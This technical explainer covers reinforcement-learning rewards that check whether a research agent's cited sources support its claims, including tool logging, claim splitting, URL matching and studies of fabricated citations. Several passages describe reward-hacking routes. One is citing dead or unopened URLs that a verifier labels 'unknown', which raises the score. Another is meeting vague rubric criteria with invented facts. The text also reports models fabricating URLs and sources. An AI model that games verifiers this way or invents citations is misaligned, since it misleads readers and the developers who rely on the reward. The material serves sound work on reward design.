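# Rewarding report writers for claims that their fetched sources support

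## What the reward checks and how it trains a report writer

A research agent is a large language model that uses a search engine and a page reader to look things up over many steps before it writes. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that these agents give a concise answer when the question has an objective one, and a structured report with citations when it does not. The citations let a reader check the report against its sources. Several recent systems make that check during training and reward the agent for statements that its sources support.

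*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) presents an open agent with a typical working loop. At each step the model can write out its reasoning, call a tool, or write its answer, where it can wrap a claim in a citation tag that carries a source's ID. Its tools are a Google search that returns snippets, a browser that returns the text of a page, and a search over scientific papers that returns paragraphs. When the model calls a tool, ordinary software outside the model runs the call and appends the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. During training the model may make at most ten calls, and the loop ends when it writes its answer. The software can save every result in a record called the tool log, which shows what the agent had retrieved when it wrote its answer.

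### One number per report

Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example runs. Shao and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on about 16,000 of them, most generated with GPT-5. Imitation teaches the formats of tool calls and citations well enough, but Li and colleagues point out that a model that only copies finished runs never learns from its own failed searches. Developers then switch to reinforcement learning.

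In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. One complete attempt at a task, from first search to final report, is a rollout. A scoring procedure assigns each rollout a single number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable. The algorithm receives only the reward. If a report scores 0.6 because four of its ten claims had no support, the algorithm receives no information about which four.

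A reward of 0.6 means little by itself, since it could be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), deals with this by training another model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the extra model. The policy produces a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each rollout gets an advantage:

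A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The update makes a rollout's tokens (words or pieces of words) more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A cap on the ratio between new and old probabilities limits how much one update can gain, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, while Shao and colleagues, whose rollouts include live web searches, used eight.

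Suppose the policy writes four reports for one prompt, and they score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The table shows their advantages beside those of three other invented groups.

| Rewards of the four reports | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.224 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.224 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
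| 0.63, 0.61, 0.59, 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.022 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Only relative differences in reward within the group affect training, so subtracting 0.3 from every reward changes nothing, and neither does shrinking the spread to a tenth. When all four reports tie, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a tiny constant to the denominator to keep the division defined in that case. A claim check that gives all four reports 80 per cent therefore contributes nothing on that prompt, however accurate it is.

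A reward gives a report writer little to learn from when its reports all get nearly the same score. Xie and colleagues had this problem twice while designing a score for open-ended reports. They first had a judge model mark each criterion as not satisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied, and about half of the scores came out near the maximum. Then they had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger model and record a win, a tie or a loss. The policy lost nearly every time, so its scores fell close to zero and were useless for training. Other researchers remove the cases where scores don't differ. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, and Shao and colleagues delete newly generated grading criteria on which all the rollouts score the same.

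Near-ties carry a different risk. In the group that runs from 0.63 down to 0.57, the whole spread could come from a judge model that scores the same text slightly differently each time, and the division would make that noise count as much as a real difference in quality. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models adapted to legal work, describes scoring the same completion several times and discarding any judge set-up in which the variation between repeat scores dominates the differences between completions. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but skips the division, which would give the near-tied group advantages of only ±0.03 and ±0.01. Without the division, however, kinds of task whose rewards vary widely dominate the update, which is why *Thomson* keeps it.

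Standard GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the best report in the group contains one invented claim among thirty sound ones, the update makes the invented claim more probable along with the rest. The policy can still learn to avoid inventions, because over thousands of groups the reports that contain them score a little lower on average, but this learning is slow and mixed with the effects of everything else that changed the score. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) warns that with a single reward at the end of a long run, updates tend to collapse into a coarse "overall good/bad" fit. It goes back to PPO, which uses an extra model to supply a signal for each token. A research agent's rollout also contains text from web pages, and Shao and colleagues exclude those tokens from the calculation so that the update covers only what the policy wrote.

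### Why the final answer is not enough

The simplest reward for a research agent compares its final answer with a known correct one. Li and colleagues define it as a function of those two answers alone, such as an exact match or a measure of word overlap. It works for questions with short answers, and much of the early training of search agents relied on it. But nothing else in the output affects the score. An agent asked what year a treaty entered into force gets full marks for the right year, even if it adds three invented sentences about the negotiations or answers from memory without opening a page.

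Long reports have no known correct answer to compare with, as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) notes. The usual substitute is a rubric reward, in which a judge model scores the report against a list of written criteria. Rubrics measure coverage and depth reasonably well but are much weaker at catching invented facts. In *DR Tulu*, Shao and colleagues give the judge the question, the report and one criterion, but no source text. A report can satisfy a criterion such as "the response should discuss benchmarks" with benchmarks that do not exist, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well on vague criteria by hallucinating facts. They found that only 22 per cent of criteria made a specific factual demand when the model that wrote them had no access to search, compared with 56 per cent when it had search results.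 Specific criteria help with the facts they name, but a long report makes many statements that no criterion mentions.

*Thomson* concludes that a judge without retrieval cannot reliably verify correctness. It therefore uses rubrics to grade the quality of reasoning, and separate rewards with access to the documents to check correctness. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly observes that a report can do well on overall quality while its individual citations remain unverifiable.

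### From tool log to update

Rewarding a report writer for supported claims takes six steps. While the agent works, software logs the text that each search and page visit returns. Once the report is finished, a language model splits it into claims, ideally atomic ones that can each be judged alone, so that "the plant opened in 1998 and employs 400 people" becomes two claims. Software then matches each claim to evidence, normally the sources that the report cites beside it. A verifier, usually another language model, compares the claim with the evidence and returns a verdict such as supported, unsupported or unknown. A formula turns the verdicts into one number, typically between 0 and 1, and combines it with the rubric reward and any rewards for other behaviour the developers want to encourage. The training algorithm then normalises the total within the group and updates the policy.

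Systems differ in how they carry out these steps. Shao and colleagues store snippets under the IDs that the policy uses in its citations, and their verifier reads the snippets cited for each claim. Xie and colleagues extract pairs of a fact and a web address, retrieve the pages and label each pair. *Thomson* uses software to collect the documents that each paragraph cites, and the verifier checks all of the paragraph's claims against them. In every version, errors in one step carry over into later steps. If the log is missing half of a long page, even a careful verifier will reject a claim that the missing half supports, and the policy will lose reward.

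### Faithful and true are different things

Such a reward measures faithfulness, which is whether a claim agrees with its source. Factuality is whether the claim agrees with the world. The two usually go together, but they can differ when a source is wrong. Suppose a travel page gives 1931 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, when the correct year is 1932. A report that cites the page for 1931 is faithful but false. If the report instead gives 1932 and cites the same page, it is true but unfaithful, because the page gives a different year. A verifier that reads only the cited page would pass the false report and fail the true one.

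*Thomson* gives a real example of the second problem, from an earlier training stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. The task was to summarise an English practice note on lay helpers who assist people without a lawyer in court. One summary said that courts may let these helpers address the court "in exceptional circumstances". The note mentions this power but leaves the circumstances open. The summary took the threshold from outside knowledge and presented it as the note's content. A lawyer might find the threshold quite plausible, which makes this kind of error hard to spot. The same summary also said that the note cites a court case that it doesn't mention, and got the case's citation wrong, so that claim was neither faithful to the note nor true. This summary scored 0.71, while one that kept closer to the text scored 0.94.

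The reward checks whether claims are faithful to their sources, mostly because that is easier to check than whether they are true, which is what readers care about. Chen and colleagues argue that no consistent and precise method exists for verifying the factual accuracy of a long response, whereas comparing a claim with a saved passage requires only the two texts. The drawback is that claims repeating a source's errors are rewarded too. Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. *Thomson* uses "factuality" for its check of claims against cited documents, while Chen and colleagues use it for a check against evidence from a fresh web search.

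### Earlier versions of the idea

Splitting a text into claims and checking each one began as a way to evaluate models. According to Chen and colleagues, FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) and VeriScore (2024) mostly follow the same pattern of breaking a long response into atomic claims and having a language model verify each one against documents from a retriever or search engine. Because the evidence comes from the evaluator's own search, these metrics are meant to measure factuality, regardless of what the writer had read. Chen and colleagues estimate that the original VeriScore took about two minutes per response, which is acceptable for a benchmark but too slow for scoring every rollout in training. Developers therefore first used such metrics offline, to build pairs of better and worse responses for the model to learn from. Chen and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds and used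 the check as a reward during training, for a model that answers without searching.

Rewarding models for citing sources is a separate, older line of work. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) trained models to back their answers with quoted passages, largely using human preferences between answers as the training signal. In 2024, work on fine-grained citation rewards scored citations automatically. These systems used a handful of passages per answer, whereas a report-writing agent makes many tool calls and then writes pages of text about the results.

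The systems that replaced them take the claim-by-claim check from the evaluation metrics and apply it during online training to the sources the agent itself cited, but only as a small part of a larger reward. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), for example, the citation check has a weight of 0.15 and the rubric score 0.70. A 0.1 lead on the rubric therefore adds 0.07 to the total reward, more than the 0.06 from a 0.4 lead on citations. When rubric scores clearly differ, support for claims has little effect on which reports the policy learns to imitate, though it can determine the whole update when those scores tie.

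## Recording what the agent read and catching citations to pages it never opened

A verifier can only compare a claim with saved text, and the agent's context is a poor place to save it. Xie and colleagues allow their agent up to 100 turns of tool calls. Whenever its working text passes 16,000 tokens, a second model, GPT-5-mini, compresses it into short notes, and the agent continues from those notes alone. By the time it writes the report, most of the pages are no longer in its context. The tool log therefore needs an entry for every call.

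| What to save | Why the check needs it |
|---|---|
| The URL the agent asked for, the URL that finally served the page, and the source ID if the agent cites by ID | Software uses these to match a citation to its entry |
| The exact text that the tool returned | It shows what the agent could have learned from the page |
| The time of the fetch | Pages change, and a later copy may differ |
| The point at which the tool cut a long page | A verifier can then tell a missing fact from an unread part |
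| Any summary, with the model that wrote it, its instructions and the original page | Developers can trace an error back to the summary |
| Failed calls and their error messages | A page that never loaded should not count as read |

Truncation can happen before or after the agent reads a page. If the tool cuts the page first, the log matches what the agent saw, and a claim that only the missing part supports cannot have come from that visit. If the logging software cuts the page afterwards to save space, the verifier may wrongly reject claims that came from the missing part.

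A log entry for a page summary needs several fields because the summary depends on the question. In Xie and colleagues' system, the page reader takes a URL and a goal, such as finding a company's revenue, and GPT-5-mini returns the relevant passages with a short summary. Two visits to the same page with different goals return different text, so a log with one entry per URL would lose one of them. Their cache stores the original page, the goal and the extract together. They collected about four million of these triples, which they filtered and used to train the model to extract information. The same records could supply evidence for a reward.

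Shao and colleagues found that their model kept improving even after extended training with a tool that constantly returned errors. A broken tool can therefore go unnoticed in benchmark scores, but a log that records failed calls will show it.

### The text the agent saw or the whole page

With both versions saved, developers have to choose which one the verifier reads. The choice changes the verdict only when a claim appears in one version but not the other.

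| Where the claim appears | Check against the text the agent saw | Check against the full page |
|---|---|---|
| In both | Pass | Pass |
| Only in the full page, in a part the agent never received | Fail | Pass |
| Only in a summary that misreports the page | Pass | Fail |
| In neither | Fail | Fail |

Suppose the tool returns the first ten pages of a long annual report, and the agent cites the report for a fact that appears on page 60. The fact came from the model's memory, another source or a guess. A reader who follows the citation will find support for the claim, which is a reason to pass it. But passing it also rewards the agent for guessing what an unread page contains, and the next guess may be wrong.

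Suppose the summariser turns 3.4 million into 4.3 million, and the agent copies the figure. Checking the claim against the summary would reward the agent and leave the reader with a wrong number, while checking it against the full page would catch the error but penalise the agent, which was never shown the right number. Truncating a page causes a milder version of this problem. A snippet may give a drug's benefit but stop before the sentence that limits it to patients under 50.

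In DR Tulu, a system by Shao and colleagues, the verifier reads only the stored snippets that a claim cites, all of which the agent saw. When a claim cites several IDs, the software joins their snippets and a judge model rates how well the combined text supports the claim. Scoring doesn't require fetching anything again. Snippet citations also give the reader a specific passage to check, whereas commercial agents usually link to a whole page.

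The weakness of this design is that the evidence is sometimes thin and its form changes after training. In training, the software truncates long web pages, but when people use the finished model, an 8-billion-parameter model summarises them instead. The agent therefore learns to cite under a reward that uses the pages' original wording, then works partly from summaries that may contain mistakes. Shao and colleagues tested a different mismatch, a change in the software that fetches pages, and found little effect on performance.

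In Xie and colleagues' system, QUEST, the agent reads summaries written by GPT-5-mini, while the verifier, also GPT-5-mini, reads the retrieved pages. The verifier can therefore catch facts that a summary got wrong, but using the same model for both jobs makes this less likely, since a model that misreads a table once may well misread it again.

Whether claims are checked against snippets or whole pages also affects comparisons between systems. Shao and colleagues tested several agents on 47 expert-written questions about disease-causing gene variants and measured how many cited claims had full support. They checked claims against the cited snippets where an agent supplied them, and fetched the whole page where it gave only a URL. A whole page contains more text that could support a claim, so the agents that gave only URLs probably had the easier test.

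If a system logs both the full page and the text that the agent saw, the text that the agent saw is the better basis for the reward, because the agent can only control how it uses what it received. Developers can use the full page to find out whether the summariser or the truncation limit is causing errors, which they can fix without changing the policy.

### Credit for a page the agent never opened

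A citation is unopened if its page or source ID does not appear in the tool log. In DR Tulu, an ID outside the store has no snippet, so the judge has no evidence to read. QUEST's agent cites URLs, and the reward fetches the pages itself. Xie and colleagues describe no step that checks cited URLs against the agent's visits, so, as described, a page the agent never opened can earn full credit.

An agent could cite a page it never opened in two ways. It might see the page's title in the search results and cite it, or it might state a well-known fact from memory and attach the address of an encyclopaedia article that probably contains it. If the retrieved page supports the fact, the verifier labels the citation as supported, and the reader loses nothing. But the reward then encourages the agent to guess addresses, which works for famous subjects and fails for obscure ones, where people need a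 research agent most.

Some parts of QUEST's training discourage citing unopened pages. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated example reports in which GPT-5-mini had inserted citations using the record of pages visited. The agent's compressed notes also include a list of visited URLs, and the agent is instructed to leave out URLs that appeared only in search results. Comparing the cited URLs with that list would take almost no compute, although a log kept by software would be safer than the model's own list.

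QUEST's citation score may ignore dead URLs. The score is the number of supported citations divided by the number of supported and unsupported ones, so it leaves out any that the verifier labels unknown. Xie and colleagues do not state which label a page gets when it fails to load, but "unknown" is the natural one. Their own test suggests that the label may vary with the judge. Two models labelled 500 pairs of claims and URLs and agreed on 91.8 per cent of them, and most of the disagreements involved inaccessible pages or partial support. A fixed rule for inaccessible pages would have prevented most disagreements about them. The released training scripts should show how QUEST labels these pages.

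If dead URLs do count as unknown, a policy can raise its reward by citing them. A report with six supported and four unsupported citations scores 0.6. If the four unsupported citations pointed to dead URLs instead, the score would be six out of six, or 1.0. At a rubric score of 0.8, this would lift the total reward from 0.72 to 0.80. Xie and colleagues do not report how often unknown labels occurred during training, so it is unclear whether their policy learned to do this.

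Treating every unknown as unsupported would remove the loophole, but it would punish honest citations to sites that block automated visitors. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from three commercial models. Depending on the model, between 6.6 and 17.0 per cent of the URLs returned the "forbidden" error that sites often send to bots, and most of these URLs belonged to academic publishers and similar sites. The tool log avoids this problem because the verifier can use the saved text of any page the agent read during the run, even if the page no longer loads. If the log has no entry for the page, the citation fails.

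### Penalties for unopened citations

Shao and colleagues include a graded penalty. They calculate the share of a report's distinct cited IDs that exist in the store, and set it to zero if the report cites nothing. The citation reward is 0.4 times this share plus 0.6 times the average score of the claims. Because the share counts distinct IDs, an invented ID attached to ten claims lowers it only once.

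Two hypothetical reports show how this compares with other rules. Each makes 20 claims and cites a different source for each claim. In report A, the cited sources support 17 claims and don't support one, and the other two claims cite IDs that are missing from the log. In report B, the cited sources support 14 claims and don't support the other six, and every cited ID is in the log.

| Rule for unopened citations | Report A | Report B |
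|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the score | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Score the claim zero, and give the share of existing IDs a weight of 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Score the claim zero | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Score the whole report zero | 0 | 0.70 |

Leaving unopened citations out of the score gives report A a nearly perfect result. Scoring the claim zero treats an unopened source like one that doesn't support the claim, and it saves money because software can apply the rule before calling the verifier. The weighted version narrows the gap between the two reports' scores, since report B gets the full 0.4 just for citing IDs that exist. Once every rollout in a group does that, they all get the same 0.4, and it no longer affects training.

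Scoring the whole report zero for one bad citation is the strongest deterrent, but early in training every rollout in a group may contain an invented ID, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every score is zero. The rule also magnifies mistakes by the matching software. Rao and colleagues counted an average of 41 URLs per report for OpenAI's deep research agent. If the software wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good citations, about a third of reports with 41 good citations will score zero. The rule is reasonable for source IDs, where matching is an exact lookup, but dangerous for URLs.

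Some reports cite a paper by author, title and year without a link or an ID. Software can look for such a reference in a bibliographic database such as Crossref, OpenAlex or PubMed, but the result depends on how strict the match is. Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used questions about papers that do not exist, so the study had to confirm that nothing similar was on record. The first check rejected any candidate whose title came within a few characters of a title in the databases. The second compared candidates with the top search results by meaning. In a calibration test, the second check rejected all 30 known near-duplicate pairs, but also three of six pairs of related but different papers.

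That over-caution suits Naboulsi's purpose, but a reward that matched references as loosely would accept an invented paper that resembles a real one. A very strict match would reject a real paper over a typo. Naboulsi treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still identifies the intended work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one. Even a perfect match shows only that the work exists, so the reward must also check the log to confirm that the agent read it.

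### Matching a cited URL to the log

Source IDs make matching easy, but many agents cite URLs, and one document can have several. A short link redirects to a publisher's page. A preprint has an abstract page, a PDF and often an HTML version, and each URL may include a version number. QUEST's page cache matches full URLs exactly, which works well for a cache because a miss only leads to another fetch. If a penalty used the same rule, a miss would lower the policy's reward even though it had read the page.

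A safer matcher first ignores URL differences that rarely matter, such as "http" versus "https", a final slash or a tracking code. It then compares the citation with both the URL the agent requested and the one that served the page. For preprints and journal articles, it can compare the document's identifier instead of the address. If there is still no match, the software can fetch the cited page and check whether its text is nearly identical to a logged page. The matcher should not delete everything after a question mark in a URL, because some sites put the article number there and thousands of separate articles would be treated as one.

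Lenient matching is fairly safe if the verifier then checks the claim against the logged text. If the agent opens a paper's abstract page and cites the PDF, the matcher can accept the citation, but the verifier will have only the abstract, so a claim about a table on page 9 will fail. Similarly, an agent that read version 1 and cites version 2 should get credit only for claims that version 1 supports, because the figures may have changed.

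Automatically testing whether a URL works produces many more false alarms than checking the log. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of the "forbidden" pages in a real browser, 99.7 per cent were live. Reddit, which supplied 18.2 per cent of GPT-5.1's citations, limits automated requests so heavily that they checked some of its pages by hand and then counted them all as working. Counting them as dead would have raised GPT-5.1's rate of failing links from 8.5 to 26.7 per cent. Automated tests can also miss invented URLs, because some sites return a normal-looking page for any address.

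### How often agents cite pages that do not exist

Commercial systems do not publish their tool logs, so outside researchers cannot directly count citations to pages the agent never opened. They can check whether a cited page exists, but this does not catch real pages that the agent cited without opening.

Rao and colleagues ran the test on answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English from a benchmark called DeepResearch Bench. Their software extracted the URLs and requested each one. If a request failed for any reason other than a "forbidden" error, the software looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a failing URL as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. The table gives their results for ten systems.

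| System | URLs | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 0% |
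| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The abstract gives 53,090 URLs for this part of the study, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent more URLs than models with simple search (10.7 against 4.8 per cent). That gap comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied 73 per cent of the agents' URLs. OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may only be able to cite pages it has visited, but they could not verify this from outside.

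They describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but this is doubtful. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that has disappeared without being archived counts as hallucinated. In this part of the study, they also count timeouts and most server errors as failures, yet 89 per cent of a separate sample of 600 URLs with unclear responses were live or blocked. Their range of 3 to 13 per cent, for systems from 2024 and 2025, could therefore be too high or too low.

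The share of URLs that fail to load also varies by subject. In a second test, Rao and colleagues put expert-written questions from 32 fields to three newer models and collected 168,021 URLs, of which 8.2 per cent failed to load, whether stale or invented. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate ranged from 4.0 per cent in mathematics to 17.4 per cent in healthcare.

Many of these failures are easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool that tests URLs and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. The share of failing links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing URLs that the tool had already flagged. These figures measure only whether links work, and a model can replace a dead link with a live page that does not support the claim.

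*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on published academic surveys, describes two citation errors. In one report, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a nonexistent ResearchGate address for a claim about counting bus passengers. In another, OpenAI's agent cited a real paper and described its method correctly, but credited it to a researcher named Kulkarni, who was not among its authors. Checking citations against a log of the pages the agent opened would catch the first error but miss the second. Software that only tests whether links work might have missed the first error too, because ResearchGate blocks automated requests.

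The benchmark reports how many cited statements match their sources, counting a dead link as a mismatch, but not how often each kind of mismatch occurs. OpenAI's agent had a match rate of 79 per cent and Gemini's had 73 per cent. OpenAI's 21 per cent mismatch rate is about twice the share of its URLs that failed in Rao and colleagues' test. The two studies used different questions and counted different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that misreported real sources are at least as common as dead links.

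Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, may make invented citations more common. One possible explanation is that it rewards answers that look well sourced, and a reader who doesn't check can't tell a fake citation from a real one. To test this, Naboulsi registered predictions in advance, then gave 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models at different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had no correct source. Fabrication rose from 4.8 to 56.7 per cent with post-training.

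Asking explicitly for citations raised fabrication in the post-trained models, while the three original base models, which had no post-training, fabricated less. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 when Naboulsi added three more models. Asking for a longer answer did not produce the same increase. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no labels for which ones were real. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they cited more.

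However, the main prediction failed. Naboulsi expected that if the reward were teaching models to fabricate, the increase would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, but no such pattern appeared. The test had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting the effect with twelve models, but no effect appeared with fifteen either. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because the model that judged the citations relied on web searches that became less reliable during the study, so it labelled some real works as fake. Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven", since the models may simply have been following an instruction to provide sources. A direct test would train two copies of the same report writer, only one with a penalty for unopened citations, and count the invented sources in each.

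## Splitting a report into claims

After software matches a citation to a page in the log, the verifier compares that page with a piece of the report. That piece may be a whole sentence, an atomic claim, or a claim paired with one of its citations. The reward is usually the share of pieces that pass, and one sentence can yield very different shares depending on how the splitter, the model that divides the report, breaks it up.

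Suppose a report introduces a company's Leeds plant and continues, "It opened in 1998 and employs 400 people", citing the company's website. The page the agent read lists two plants. Leeds opened in 1998 and has 350 staff, and Hull opened in 2004 and has 400. The report therefore has the right year but the wrong headcount.

| Unit | What the verifier checks | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | "It opened in 1998 and employs 400 people" | Unsupported, since neither plant fits both facts | 0 of 1 |
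| Atomic claims, pronoun left in | "It opened in 1998"; "It employs 400 people" | Both supported, the second by the Hull figure | 2 of 2 |
| Atomic claims, name restored | "The Leeds plant opened in 1998"; "The Leeds plant employs 400 people" | One supported, one unsupported | 1 of 2 |
| Finer claims, name restored | The same two, plus "The company has a plant in Leeds" and "The Leeds plant employs people" | Three supported, one unsupported | 3 of 4 |
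| Claim and citation pairs, with the citation attached only to the nearest fact | "The Leeds plant employs 400 people" and its link | Unsupported, and the opening year goes unchecked | 0 of 1 |

Splitting the sentence into two claims, with the plant's name in place of the pronoun, gives the fairest score. If the sentence is scored as one claim, the report gets no credit for the correct year. If the pronoun is left in, the verifier accepts an unsupported claim. The finer split raises the score by adding two claims that almost no report would get wrong.

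Whole sentences are simple to score, and *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for scientific research agents, has a judge check whether the citations fully support each sentence. But verifiers can be too lenient with long statements. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes multi-part statements that the splitter left whole and the verifier then accepted on partial evidence.

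Scoring each pair of a claim and a cited source gives a different result from scoring each atomic claim when a claim cites several sources. If a claim has three links and only one supports it, it scores 1 of 3 when pairs are counted, but 1 of 1 if the verifier reads the three sources together. QUEST counts pairs, while DR Tulu joins the cited snippets. Counting pairs discourages an agent from adding irrelevant links, but it marks a claim as unsupported if the claim needs two sources together.

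### Selecting the statements to check

Reports also contain advice, opinions and sentences that only introduce what comes next. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a splitter that first decides whether each sentence contains anything checkable. If a sentence mixes fact and opinion, Claimify rewrites it to keep only the fact. It then resolves ambiguities before splitting the sentence.

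The Claimify paper compares Claimify with other splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, running every method on GPT-4o. Three annotators had marked which sentences in those answers contained a factual claim.

| Splitter | Claims extracted | Factual sentences that yielded a claim | Other sentences correctly skipped | Claims that follow from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 67.8% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
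| Claimify | 12,406 | 93.9% | 88.3% | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 99.5% | 6.5% | 96.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 99.6% | 2.7% | 89.1% |

The comparison is a little unfair to SAFE and DnD, whose prompts give no instructions for sentences without a factual claim. Still, both kinds of error would matter in training. A splitter like DnD sends opinions to the verifier, and since no source supports them, the policy loses reward for offering any analysis. A splitter like VeriScore skips about a third of the factual sentences, so the policy loses no reward for inventing facts in those sentences.

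Selection is also hard in long research reports. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such reports, sorts claims into six types. Type A claims have their own citation, while types B and C rely on a citation elsewhere in the same paragraph or in an earlier one. Types D to F cover structural statements, statements internal to the report, and claims with no recoverable source. Han and colleagues measured their splitters with F1, which combines precision (the share of picked items that are right) and recall (the share of right items that are picked). Depending on the model and the number of sentences it read at once, F1 was 79 to 81 for separating types A to C from the rest, but 59 to 69 for assigning the exact type.

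In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied answers to questions about videos. Their best model identified checkable sentences with 84.2 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on checkable sentences and its accuracy on uncheckable ones.

### Restoring names, dates and scope

Decontextualisation means adding what a claim needs to make sense on its own, such as the name behind a pronoun. A claim can read well and still lack important context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and reject the claim, although the original sentence was correct. But a claim that "the court" made Bush president by halting the Florida recount doesn't need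 to say which court.

They therefore test whether missing context changes the verdict. A model rewrites each claim with as much context as possible, and the system searches for evidence for both versions and checks each one. The two verdicts disagreed for 11.5 to 13.5 per cent of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine. Verdicts would probably change less often with a reward that checks cited pages, because missing context can't send a search to the wrong pages, though the verifier can still match a pronoun to the wrong plant.

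Adding context to a claim can also put a second fact back into it. If the year is wrong in "The Leeds plant, which opened in 1998, employs 400 people", the claim fails even if the headcount is right. *DnDScore* (2024) extracts each claim in both a short form and a form with its context, which makes it easier to see which fact a verdict concerns.

Some sentences are ambiguous even in context. If a report says that AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", this could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company, or one field at each. When the surrounding text doesn't show which meaning is intended, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.

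### Carrying citations over to each claim

A splitter has to decide which citations go with each claim. Wan and colleagues copy all of a sentence's citations to every claim in it. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, gives each citation only its own part of the sentence. In its example, "X achieves 95% [1], while Y runs in 10ms [2]", source [1] has to support only "X achieves 95%".

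Copying all of a sentence's citations to each of its claims can penalise a carefully cited sentence. Wan and colleagues measure recall as the share of claims fully supported by their citations taken together, and precision as the share of claim-citation pairs in which the citation is relevant. If both citations in the *RefVerifier* example are correct, copying produces four pairs, but the citation is relevant in only two, so recall is 100 per cent and precision is 50 per cent. Assigning citations by position avoids this, but can fail when a writer puts one citation at the end of a sentence to cover everything before it.

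Ordinary software should copy each sentence's citation list to the claims taken from it, because it would do so without mistakes. When Wan and colleagues had language models do the copying, the best one reproduced the list exactly for 86.4 per cent of claims.

Writers also leave citations out when an earlier one still applies. *AstaBench* lets consecutive sentences share citations, and *RefVerifier* looks for neighbouring sentences that rest on the same source. Han and colleagues go further and have a model find the earlier sentences that a sentence depends on. The verifier may then use

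V(s) = C(s) ∪ the citations of every sentence in R(s)

C(s) is the set of citations in sentence s, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences that s depends on. In the paper's example, a report cites a source for laboratory solar cells with efficiencies above 45 per cent. The next sentence attributes the increase in efficiency to layers of different semiconductors and has no citation, so it inherits the first sentence's citation.

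If the model points to the wrong sentence, the verifier reads the wrong source and may reject a claim that the right source supports. Han and colleagues argue that mistakes in this step do little harm, because a claim passes only if the inherited source supports it, but that protects only against false passes.

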